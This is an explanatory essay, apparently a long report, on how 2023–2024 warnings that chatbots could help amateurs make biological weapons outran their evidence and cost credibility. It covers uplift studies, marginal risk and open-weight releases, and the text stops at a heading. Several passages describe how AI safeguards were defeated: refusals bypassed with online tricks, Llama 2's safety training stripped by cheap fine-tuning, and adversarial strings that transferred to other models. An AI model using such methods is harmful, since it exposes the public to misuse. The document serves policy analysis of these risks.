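# Overstated evidence in AI safety advocacy, 2023–2024, and what it cost in credibility

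## What it takes to show that an AI model adds risk

In 2023 and 2024, many advocates of AI regulation argued that chatbots could soon help amateurs build biological weapons. Some added that companies were risking catastrophe by letting anyone download their models, and that far more capable systems were close. Controlled studies from early 2024 found that the chatbots available then gave people little or no measurable help beyond what the internet already offered, and opponents of regulation used those results.

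The dispute mattered because governments were then deciding which tests to require of developers and whether to restrict the release of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. An overstated warning pushes officials towards acting too early and, once someone exposes the overstatement, towards waiting too long.

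### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Suppose forty people who have never mended a dripping tap each get an hour to try. Twenty may use a search engine and instructional videos, and fourteen of them succeed. The other twenty may use those and a chatbot, and fifteen succeed. Three quarters of the chatbot users mended the tap, but the uplift is only one person in twenty, and chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. Without the first group, called the control group, an experimenter could not tell how many of the fifteen successes were due to the chatbot.

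Measuring added risk is even harder in biology. Bengio and colleagues explain that treaties, security laws and information hazards (information that could cause harm if published) constrain this research, so researchers often test people on harmless substitute tasks. Even a good uplift study therefore provides only indirect evidence about dangerous tasks.

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. A hardware shop that starts selling bolt cutters in a town where three other shops stock them adds very little to the risk of burglary, however well its cutters work. Marginal risk concerns harm in the world, so unlike uplift, which concerns what people can do in a test, it also depends on how many people want to do harm, what else they lack and how well society defends itself. If *p*₀ is the chance of an attack in a given period without the model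 and *p*₁ the chance with it, the marginal risk is *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the expected extra harm is roughly that difference multiplied by the damage an attack would do. Two people may agree that the difference is tiny and still disagree about regulation because one of them is considering an attack that causes a pandemic.

Added risk should be reported as the risk with the model minus the risk without it, because a percentage increase means little without the starting level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

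*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists what an analyst must do before claiming that a model adds risk. Most of the steps do not concern what the model can answer. The analyst must identify the threat and who poses it, describe the existing risk and defences, provide evidence of the added risk, consider how easily new defences could meet it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

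Estimates of added risk also depend on which existing tools a model is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a small trial of how well Beam helped a novice with planning, compared with Kimi K3, another open model. It concluded that neither gave material help. Comparing two models can show that the new one is no worse than the other, but it cannot by itself show how much either adds to what people can already do with the internet. If every developer compares its model only with the last release, risk may rise in steps that each look negligible, which *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance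 of AI, likens to slowly boiling a frog. In the 2023–2024 dispute over biological risk, the relevant baseline was nearly always the internet.

### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A company that offers a chatbot on its website can record who uses it, turn users away or withdraw it. The company has no such control over downloaded weights, which people can run offline, modify and share.

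A presidential order directed NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, to study open-weight models, and the agency's 2024 report described the consequences of releasing them. Users can adapt an open-weight model well beyond its developer's intentions and remove its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. The developer can't see what users do with the model or take it back. NTIA acknowledged that safeguards on closed models also fail, but the developer of a closed model can repair them.

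NTIA counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it passes three tests. The risk must exceed that from comparable closed models, exceed that from other technology such as search engines, and come from future releases, since nobody can recall weights already in circulation. The agency conceded that the available evidence could hardly settle whether a risk passes these tests, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. Proof strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the release that the restriction would have prevented. This makes it harder to argue for precaution, and it helps explain why some advocates spoke as though the proof already existed.

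### Information and skill

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) write that owning a good recipe book does not make anyone a Michelin-starred chef.

Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) applied the idea most fully to the chatbot debate, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that September. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and her co-authors reviewed the record of state weapons programmes and of terrorist plots and attacks. They found that developing biological weapons was "anything but straightforward". Living organisms evolve and react to their surroundings and to handling, so they stay unpredictable at every stage, whereas nuclear materials behave in physically predictable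 ways. Working with organisms takes a long period of trial and error, so Lentzos and colleagues rate the skill of handling them as a greater barrier than obtaining materials. They argue that if the work were simple, more states and terrorist groups would have managed it. The use of such weapons has been rare, and violent non-state groups have managed only basic attempts.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, drew on the former American and Soviet bioweapons programmes to show that gathering information and expertise did not guarantee success. According to a George Mason University summary of her work (2024), new AI tools do not remove the barrier to bioweapons, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve.

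History shows how hard the task was for people without an AI model, but not what a patient and accurate adviser would change. Rarity may also reflect a lack of interest as much as a lack of ability. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given the novices wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only thing that held them back. Developers can correct bad advice, which weakens the case for treating tacit knowledge as a permanent barrier. Lentzos has since emphasized people who already have training. In October 2026, Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, quoted her as saying that AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it.

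### Four gaps between claim and evidence

The most common error is to treat a future model as a present one. Lentzos and colleagues recall that in July 2023 British intelligence experts rated AI as the equivalent of an extremely junior analyst. It may have been reasonable to expect much more of later models, but that is a forecast and needs its own support, such as a measured trend, a date and the conditions on which it depends. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* distinguishes "established present fact" from "a serious but prospective risk". Sceptics make the same error in reverse when they assume that a null result (a finding of no statistically significant difference, which does not show that there is none) from one generation of models will hold for the next.

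A chatbot that answers a dangerous question accurately has given absolute help, but whether it has given added help depends on what the questioner could have found without it. In its 2023 account of GPT-4, quoted by Lentzos and colleagues, OpenAI described the information at issue as publicly accessible but hard to find, and identified the danger as the time a user would save. Kapoor and colleagues observe that researchers can look at the same accurate output and reach opposite conclusions about risk, depending on whether they compare it with what a user could find on the internet.

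Some claims that a model adds risk treat knowledge as if it were the whole task. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe a chain that runs from malicious intent through laboratory work to an attack, with information typically near the start. In December 2024 they knew of no empirical study that connected what people learn from a chatbot with success at any later step. To see why that connection matters, suppose a task has five independent steps and a novice has a one in five chance of completing each. The novice finishes one time in 3,125. A tool that doubles the success rate at the planning step doubles the chance of finishing to two in 3,125, a large relative increase but a small absolute one. If the novice cannot do one of the later steps at all, better planning does not raise the chance of finishing.

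Real steps are not so independent, and good advice might help at several of them. This is why Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, want evaluators to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. They also warn against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work.

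Finally, speakers sometimes state a possibility as a probability. A single plausible route is enough to show that something is possible, but showing that it is likely also requires some idea of how many people will try, with what resources, and how often they will fail. The field made this mistake before chatbots existed. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) describes what he calls the standard narrative, in which simpler techniques and widely available organisms put biological weapons within easy reach. This narrative led a US commission on weapons of mass destruction to predict in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. Adalja, a physician who works on biosecurity, admits that he presented the narrative countless times in his own lectures, though with a caveat about tacit knowledge. In 2024, Lentzos and colleagues still described the use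 of biological weapons as rare.

Even so, a low chance of enormous harm is a coherent reason for precaution, but someone who says that the harm is coming needs different evidence.

### Who was speaking

The warnings came from quite different people who did not all say the same thing, though critics often wrote as if a single movement had issued them.

The boldest wording tended to come from headline writers, as in Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy", which Lentzos and colleagues cite. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote of shorter research time for non-experts in its document on GPT-4. But Peppin and colleagues note that media reports often featured the heads of AI companies and think tanks, and that this reporting shaped public debate and then policy.

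Officials mostly spoke of what AI could do. Before the November 2023 AI safety summit, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. The Biden administration's executive order, issued at about the same time, set up a plan to investigate the question. Such a warning carries more weight from an official than from a columnist, however, because it may lead to rules.

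Biosecurity researchers were divided. Some ran the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that set off much of the coverage, while others, including Lentzos, thought the coverage was hype. Researchers who worked on AI safety also reported inconvenient findings. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey from April 2024, said that AI models might soon make dangerous work easier. It also reported that recent studies suggested current models were no more helpful than internet search, and that those studies were small and inconclusive.

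Policy institutes produce evidence as well as advocacy, and RAND, an American research institute, ran one of the studies that found no significant effect. Campaign groups exist to win decisions and seldom run experiments, so their accuracy depends largely on which findings they choose and how many of the caveats they keep. They campaigned on both sides. In responses to NTIA, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla urged the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, as did Microsoft and Meta. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research centre, agreed that the measure was important. These organisations did not all agree on how much risk open models add, but advocates who did not assess marginal risk were ignoring a standard that had support well beyond the AI industry.

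### What counts as a credibility cost

A credibility cost is a loss of trust or influence that can be traced to claims that went beyond their evidence. Tracing the loss is difficult because it requires a specific speaker and claim, a gap between that claim and what was known at the time, and somebody who thought less of the speaker as a result. A legislator who had been open to a bill and gives an inflated bioweapons claim as a reason for turning against it would count, as would an official who stops consulting an institute and says why. A survey would also count if it found less trust among people who had learned of the null results than among similar people who had not.

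Other setbacks can be mistaken for a loss of credibility. A company that already opposed regulation could use a null result as an argument without having lost trust in anyone. A bill may fail because of lobbying, an election or a badly drafted clause, so its failure alone is not enough to tell whether legislators believed its supporters. A conditional forecast is not refuted when its conditions aren't met, as when someone warns of what would happen without safeguards and developers then add them.

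A researcher can also lose credibility for someone else's overstatement, as when a headline exaggerates a cautious finding and a senator then discounts the researcher. Secrecy makes matters worse, because listeners cannot tell whether a speaker is withholding evidence as an information hazard or has none. And someone whose warning later proves right may still have lost people's attention in 2024 by presenting as established something that nobody had yet shown.

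## 2023: Warnings that chatbots would make biological attacks easier

Two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, described the misuse of AI in biology as "a very near-term concern", according to Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023). ChatGPT let people test this concern. In 2023 a university class, an AI company and a research institute did so and published warnings of varying strength. By November Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States, was speaking of "AI-formulated bio-weapons".

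### The MIT classroom exercise

In June 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) described an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dual-use biotechnology can serve both good and harmful ends. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who had long warned about the misuse of synthetic biology, conceived the study and drafted the paper.

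Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4, which allowed 25 questions, and to GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and other chatbots. They had an hour to get the chatbots to guide them through planning a pandemic, from choosing a pathogen to obtaining it. Each group then reported what it had learned, and the paper's findings are based on those reports.

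The chatbots suggested four pathogens, all of which researchers already regarded as pandemic threats, and gave advice on the later stages of planning. They occasionally refused, but two groups got around the refusals with tricks that anyone could find online, and the third group met no refusals. The exercise involved no laboratory work.

The exercise was good evidence that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak, because a few successful requests are enough to show that a filter can be bypassed. It was poor evidence that chatbots made biological attacks easier. No group did the task without chatbots, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the results don't show what an hour of ordinary searching would have produced. Soice and colleagues remarked that, at one stage, published instructions were detailed enough to leave little need for a chatbot, which suggests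 that chatbots added little risk at that stage. They also acknowledged in their methods section that this was a "qualitative classroom exercise" without repeated prompts or detailed records.

The abstract gives a different impression from the body of the paper. In the abstract, the researchers wrote that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". In the body, they wrote that chatbots "cannot yet" take non-experts through the process of reliably causing a pandemic. They explained that none of the four pathogens was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, because each was either out of a non-scientist's reach or unlikely to spread widely enough. They attributed the chatbots' failure mainly to how little the public knows about suitable pathogens, and much less to the limits of the chatbots.

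That explanation makes the claim a conditional forecast: once scientists identify a worse pathogen and publish the finding, untrained people will be able to obtain it. It also assumes that information is the main obstacle. The authors considered people without laboratory skills and argued that they could pay others to do the work, but the class did not test whether that would succeed. On this basis they recommended that independent experts evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3, released in 2020, before the general public gets access, because the consequences of failure in pandemic biology are too severe to take chances. This argument for precaution did not depend on the stronger claim in the abstract.

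### Anthropic's testing and Amodei's forecast

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, had more evidence but published less of it. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning its model through a private interface that lacked the monitoring on the public version. This was red teaming, in which experts play the adversary and try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported for the news site Semafor that Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, for the work.

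Anthropic published its conclusions on 26 July 2023 in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. It found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level, rarely in most of the areas tested but often in others, and that larger models were more capable. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with using only the internet, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

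Those are claims about uplift, but Anthropic did not describe a controlled comparison behind them. Later in the same post, it listed measuring the speed-up against a search engine among the experiments it wanted to run, so "small" was still an informed opinion at that point.

The day before the post appeared, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, placed misinformation and privacy problems in the present, misuse of biology two to three years away, and threats to humanity as a whole further off. He said that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not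 put in place".

The forecast therefore depends on progress continuing, skill in dangerous biology rising with it, and some developers failing to add safeguards. To quantify progress, Amodei told senators that the number of chips used in training was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. He proposed multiplying the three to get a rough measure of a system's power. The product grows by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year, or about 32 to 8,000 over two to three years.

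Even the low end of that range is a great deal of growth, but the range describes what goes into training a model. Amodei gave no matching figures for how many of the missing steps a model of a given size could fill in. Anthropic found that larger models did better, which supports the direction of his forecast but not any particular date. Senators had nothing to check his estimate of two to three years against.

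He offered private briefings to any senator who wanted one, and said that all the officials already briefed had found the results "disquieting". Anthropic described the details as highly sensitive. The information hazard argument is reasonable for the model's answers, but less convincing for the design of the tests, because Gryphon's founder described much of it a few months later. Casagrande (2023) explained in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, written for a Senate forum in December, that his team had put several dozen questions to the models, each at least ten times. The models answered almost all of them correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. The team also put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse.

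None of that would help an attacker, and it would have been useful to the senators in July. They could also have asked how much "at least sometimes" mattered. Anthropic itself noted that causing harm often means putting together many accurate pieces of information. If a model answers correctly eight times in ten, someone who needs ten correct answers will get all ten about one time in nine, and a novice may not know which answers are wrong. However, Casagrande's comparison with earlier versions was the best public support for Amodei's view that the errors would become rarer.

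Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests before release, and accepted that such tests might slow AI development substantially. His forecast supported that proposal, so it mattered how people repeated it. His condition about safeguards disappeared almost at once. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quotes a sentence from Amodei that goes directly from the missing pieces to many more actors carrying out large-scale attacks, without mentioning guardrails. The quotation appears to come from his spoken remarks, so he may have dropped the condition himself.

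Several news reports went further than Amodei's testimony. The Washington Times (2023) reported him as warning that AI tools "will fuel" the spread of such weapons, although the same article mentioned that he had seen only early danger signs. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened by describing AI as "much closer than anticipated" to helping produce weapons of mass destruction, but Amodei had argued that progress was predictable. Fox News stayed closer to the testimony, describing a capacity that "could be just a few years away". The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) continued with "that could cause human extinction", which joined the biological risk to a longer-term danger that Amodei had discussed separately.

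His two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. In *Strategic warning for AI risk*, Anthropic reported some uplift to novices in a small controlled study, though even the best plan contained critical mistakes.

### The box at the White House

Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had already made the case to the government in person. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he took a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube to the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic "if assembled correctly", and a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* dated the visit to early 2023.

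The New York Times later published what seems to be the same story with a different main character. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance reports that Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help in 2023 and received accurate instructions. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

If both accounts describe the same box, the person who questioned the chatbot was Esvelt, an experienced genetic engineer who knew what to ask and could recognise a right answer. The demonstration showed that a chatbot could give an expert accurate instructions and that he could then collect the ingredients. It did not show that a novice could do the same, or what Esvelt would have found without ChatGPT. It also did not include assembly, the stage at which tacit knowledge matters most.

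The briefing was not an experiment, and Casagrande may well have explained all this to the officials in the room, but later readers got only the story. Hiebert introduces it by stating that chatbots "have already proven capable" of advising on attacks. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with the box and the chatbot's recipe. It keeps the words "correctly assembled" but leaves out Esvelt, so readers don't learn that an expert may have asked the questions.

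### RAND's preliminary report

RAND, the American research institute, designed a study with the comparison that the MIT class lacked. Researchers played malicious actors in fictional scenarios and planned an attack on paper, some teams with a leading language model and others with only the internet. The rules barred printed materials, including textbooks. A model that had learned from textbooks could give its users some of the same knowledge, so the study may have overstated how much the model would help a determined person who could use a library.

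The first report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, October 2023), was the most cautious of the year's warnings. It found that language models could generate "concerning text" but did not claim that they helped, and it left their effect on a real operation to future research.

In December, Casagrande, whose firm had worked on the study, told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than the others, but not the scientific side. He called the result preliminary because there were few teams. The final report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), came out the next month and found no statistically significant effect.

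Casagrande suggested that the model had not helped with the science either because it made too many errors or because the researchers did not yet know how to use it well. He expected both problems to fade with time, so he expected later models to help more. He didn't discuss a third possibility, that teams of trained researchers already knew enough for a chatbot to add little. If so, the study was a weak test of how much a chatbot would help novices, which was the public's main worry.

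### From the classroom to a vice president's speech

The MIT exercise was the easiest of these warnings to retell, so its spread is also the easiest to trace. Within days, technology and business sites had covered it in articles that included The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* and Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023). The Vox article whose headline called bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", which Lentzos and colleagues quote as typical of the coverage, made a similar claim about ChatGPT. In November, Vice President Harris gave a speech on AI, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

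| Where | Wording | What had dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, body of the paper | Chatbots "cannot yet" take non-experts through causing a pandemic | Nothing yet |
| Soice and colleagues, abstract | Models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once somebody identifies them | The present failure |
| The Decoder, headline | Chatbots "allow" people without training to create pandemic viruses | The future tense and the condition |
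| Business Insider, headline | Students came up with "new pandemic pathogens they could spread" | That the pathogens were already known and the students made nothing |
| Vox, headline | ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" | How hard the later steps are |
| Harris, speech | "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions" | Who would make them, when, and on what evidence |

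Most of the damage happened in the headlines. The text of The Decoder's article kept the paper's "if" when it reported that the number of people able to kill tens of millions might rise dramatically. But it also called a classroom exercise a "field study" by "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", presumably because MIT is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Business Insider was relaying Axios's report.

Other outlets were more careful. MIT News, which collects press coverage of the university, summarised a Vox report by Kelsey Piper as saying that language models "could make it easier" to create dangerous pathogens. The later phrase "horrifyingly easy" was a stronger claim, since a task can become easier and still be beyond nearly everyone who tries it. Matsakis attributed that phrase to "an Oxford University researcher", so by November a headline was circulating as a scientist's finding.

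Qualifiers could also disappear within a single academic paper. According to Science|Business, a site that covers research policy, the Oxford biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink had mapped the dangers of both chatbots and specialised biological design tools. The text of *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) says that language models "could" widen access to existing capabilities and "may" lower the barriers to misuse. But its grid comparing the world with and without language models describes existing capabilities in a world with them as "accessible to a larger number of individuals", with no qualifier.

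Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the British government's AI safety summit. She presented biological weapons as a harm that AI "has the potential to cause", and didn't claim that anyone had made one. But she gave no date or source, and "AI-formulated" suggests that a machine would devise the weapon, whereas the MIT students had got chatbots to tell them about known pathogens from the published literature. She also listed these weapons among the "existential threats" of AI, a category Amodei had reserved for powerful systems acting without adequate safeguards.

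Nobody can show that the phrase came from the MIT paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND had all raised similar concerns by then, and a speechwriter could have drawn on any of them or none. Most of the speech was also about other subjects. After that one sentence, Harris turned to harms that were already happening, such as a faulty algorithm that removes a patient from a health plan, and argued that these were existential for the people who suffered them. She used the biological threat to win agreement that AI could be dangerous, but gave no evidence for the threat.

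### What the doubters said

Matsakis published the fullest account of the doubters' case two weeks after the speech. She wrote that there was not yet enough evidence that language models raise the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine, and noted that RAND's final results were still to come. She also recalled the scare over online bomb recipes in 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to ban their publication after the Oklahoma City bombing. Congress eventually passed a narrow law, which Matsakis thought had not been very effective. The comparison favours the doubters in one respect, because homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people, while AI-assisted bioterrorism was still hypothetical.

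Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the George Mason University scholar who had interviewed former weapons scientists, told Matsakis that people tend to imagine the future of new technologies "as though their development was linear and straightforward" and forget the difficulties their users face. Each stage of making a weapon had needed different specialists, some of them experts in the exact pathogen. She thought AI might take over part of their work in future but could not replace their tacit knowledge.

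Amodei had described his forecast as "a straightforward extrapolation", but he was extrapolating what models can do. Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that people were held back by a lack of the help models could give, so both could be right.

Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that even after years of intense study of the virus that causes COVID-19, virologists cannot reliably predict how each new strain will behave, so an attacker could not know in advance what a new pathogen would do. This is relevant to whether someone could plan an attack with confidence, but it is less reassuring about the damage an attacker could do if they did not care about the outcome.

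Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggested that a tool adapted for biology might be more dangerous than a general chatbot, but agreed that the physical work would remain very difficult. Oliver Crook, who builds biological design tools at Oxford, told Science|Business that both kinds of AI were still "some way off" enabling people to create pandemics. He still urged caution, because physicists had once thought nuclear weapons impossible. His warning did not exaggerate what the tools could do at the time, and it got much less attention than the headlines.

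Matsakis complained that AI researchers who wrote about biological weapons rarely mentioned the arguments of people who study biosecurity. That was a fair criticism of much of the debate, but the models also alarmed Casagrande's team, who had advanced degrees in microbiology and virology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Casagrande told Matsakis that the systems were far more capable at science than he had expected. In his statement to the Senate forum, he added that a study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a year later models able to help with misuse might already be available.

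None of the doubters had measured how much a chatbot would help an attacker either. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence came from weapons programmes whose scientists had no chatbots, and Casagrande's came mostly from questioning chatbots without watching anyone use their answers. In December Casagrande acknowledged to the senators that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to show how much language models could help a malicious person, and he called this a major shortcoming of his team's work.

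## 2023: The case against releasing model weights and the first audit of its evidence

In July 2023 Meta let anyone download the weights of Llama 2, and so gave up most of its power to stop the model from helping attackers. Over the next few months, the argument about chatbots and biological weapons grew to include releases like this one.

### Why safeguards do not survive a release

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, which costs millions of dollars and gives the model its knowledge. They then fine-tune it by training it briefly on a much smaller set of examples, some of which show it how to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but removes little of what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can therefore fine-tune it again on examples that contain no refusals.

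Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that training the largest Llama 2 model would cost an individual $3 million to $6 million in rented computing. But an outside developer had removed that model's safeguards for $200. Uncensored copies of a smaller Llama 2 model were online within two days of its release.

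Some safeguards are even easier to remove. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) noted that a user could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. They also described how researchers had used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that defeated safeguards. The same strings worked on GPT-4 and Claude, so releasing one model can weaken the safeguards on others.

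A release is irreversible, and it is not always the developer's choice. Meta had offered the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved, and the weights leaked about a week later. A developer also cannot make people install a fix. People usually want security patches for ordinary software because they are protected by them, but Seger and colleagues observed that a safety update to a model often removes an ability, which gives some users a reason to keep the old copy.

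Few people disputed any of this. The disagreement was about how much a model could add once its safeguards were off.

### The exchange at the Senate forum

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted a mostly closed meeting on AI for technology executives, campaigners, researchers and more than two thirds of the Senate. Tristan Harris spoke for the Center for Humane Technology, a group he co-founded that is best known for criticising social media. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, he said that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 in a few hours for $800, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon.

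Two anonymous sources told the Post that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that the same instructions were already available on the internet. Tristan Harris maintained that the model's guidance was more detailed than anything online, and the subject then changed.

Tristan Harris's point about the cost was sound, and Gopal and colleagues soon reported an even lower figure. His point about the weapon was much weaker, because he had shown that the model would answer but not that its answer would work or that a user needed it. The senators could not check whether the instructions were correct, and Llama 2 often made things up. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had told senators that current systems, which included stronger models than Llama 2, gave only unreliable help.

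Zuckerberg was right to ask what Llama 2 added to the internet, but he offered no evidence for his answer either. If he was right, Meta's safeguards on Llama 2 were preventing very little in this area, and he might have explained what they were for. His reply also applied only to the model he had already released. He had agreed in his prepared opening that Congress should support "innovation and safeguards" (Zuckerberg, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*), but a law passed after that meeting would mostly have affected later models.

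Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that some existing open models were "totally fine" but that developers might not want to release some future ones. He also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sold access to closed models and Meta was giving a rival away. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, quoted Senator Josh Hawley calling the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". Seger and colleagues accepted that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors, and said that policymakers should take this concern seriously.

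The story gained details in retelling, this time to the advocate's disadvantage. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, from March 2024, relayed a Politico report in which Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and the room burst out laughing. The Post's reporters had not mentioned a search or laughter. Benzinga produced its article partly with an AI tool, so the added details may not be reliable.

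It also quoted an anonymous official as saying that the claim "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". If the quotation is accurate, it is a small example of lost credibility, because it shows a particular claim failing to impress a particular listener, though we can't tell whether the official had been open to persuasion beforehand. In *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, Tristan Harris recalls criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

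### What Seger and colleagues recommended

The most detailed case for restricting some releases came from more than 20 authors led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research institute. They used "open-source" for any model whose weights and design anyone could download for free. They were concerned with extreme risks, such as serious physical harm on a large scale or the disruption of essential services, from "highly capable" models, which they defined as those that perform well across a broad range of intellectual tasks, often as well as a person or better.

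Seger and colleagues began from the fact that openness has usually made software safer. Defenders and attackers can both read open code, but attackers could often have found the flaws anyway. Programmers can usually fix a flaw completely once it is found and send out the fix automatically. Seger and colleagues argued that AI models lack most of these advantages. Developers often cannot tell why a model misbehaves, their fixes tend to be partial, and nobody can make users adopt them. They concluded that openness would help attackers more as models became more capable, but called this tentative because it would vary with the model and its use.

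They then asked whether developers could get the benefits of openness in other ways. For example, a company could give outside researchers special access to a model on its servers, or release a model in stages and watch for misuse. They admitted that these substitutes would not make up for everything lost, and that openness had so far brought large net benefits.

They made five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should recognise that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first.
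2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before a release, including what others could do by modifying the model.
3. They should consider alternatives that offer some of the same benefits.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on standards for releasing each component of a model.
5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licences or fines.

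The paper did not propose a ban on the open models of 2023. Its executive summary described current capabilities as arguably still below the threshold for the most extreme risks. A footnote to the first recommendation stated that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky" and made no predictions about how risky the next generation would be.

That second disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Seger and colleagues had earlier called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. One can defend this as a planning assumption, like insuring a house against fire without predicting one, but a household can look up how often houses burn, and they had no similar data for biological attacks. In the abstract, they wrote only that the risks "may" outweigh the benefits for some models likely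 to appear in the near future, but their first recommendation was that some "will" be too risky, so a legislator could come away with either claim.

They discussed several dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and political manipulation. They did no experiments of their own on biological weapons and cited other people's work, so their case about those weapons was only as strong as those sources.

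### The hackathon

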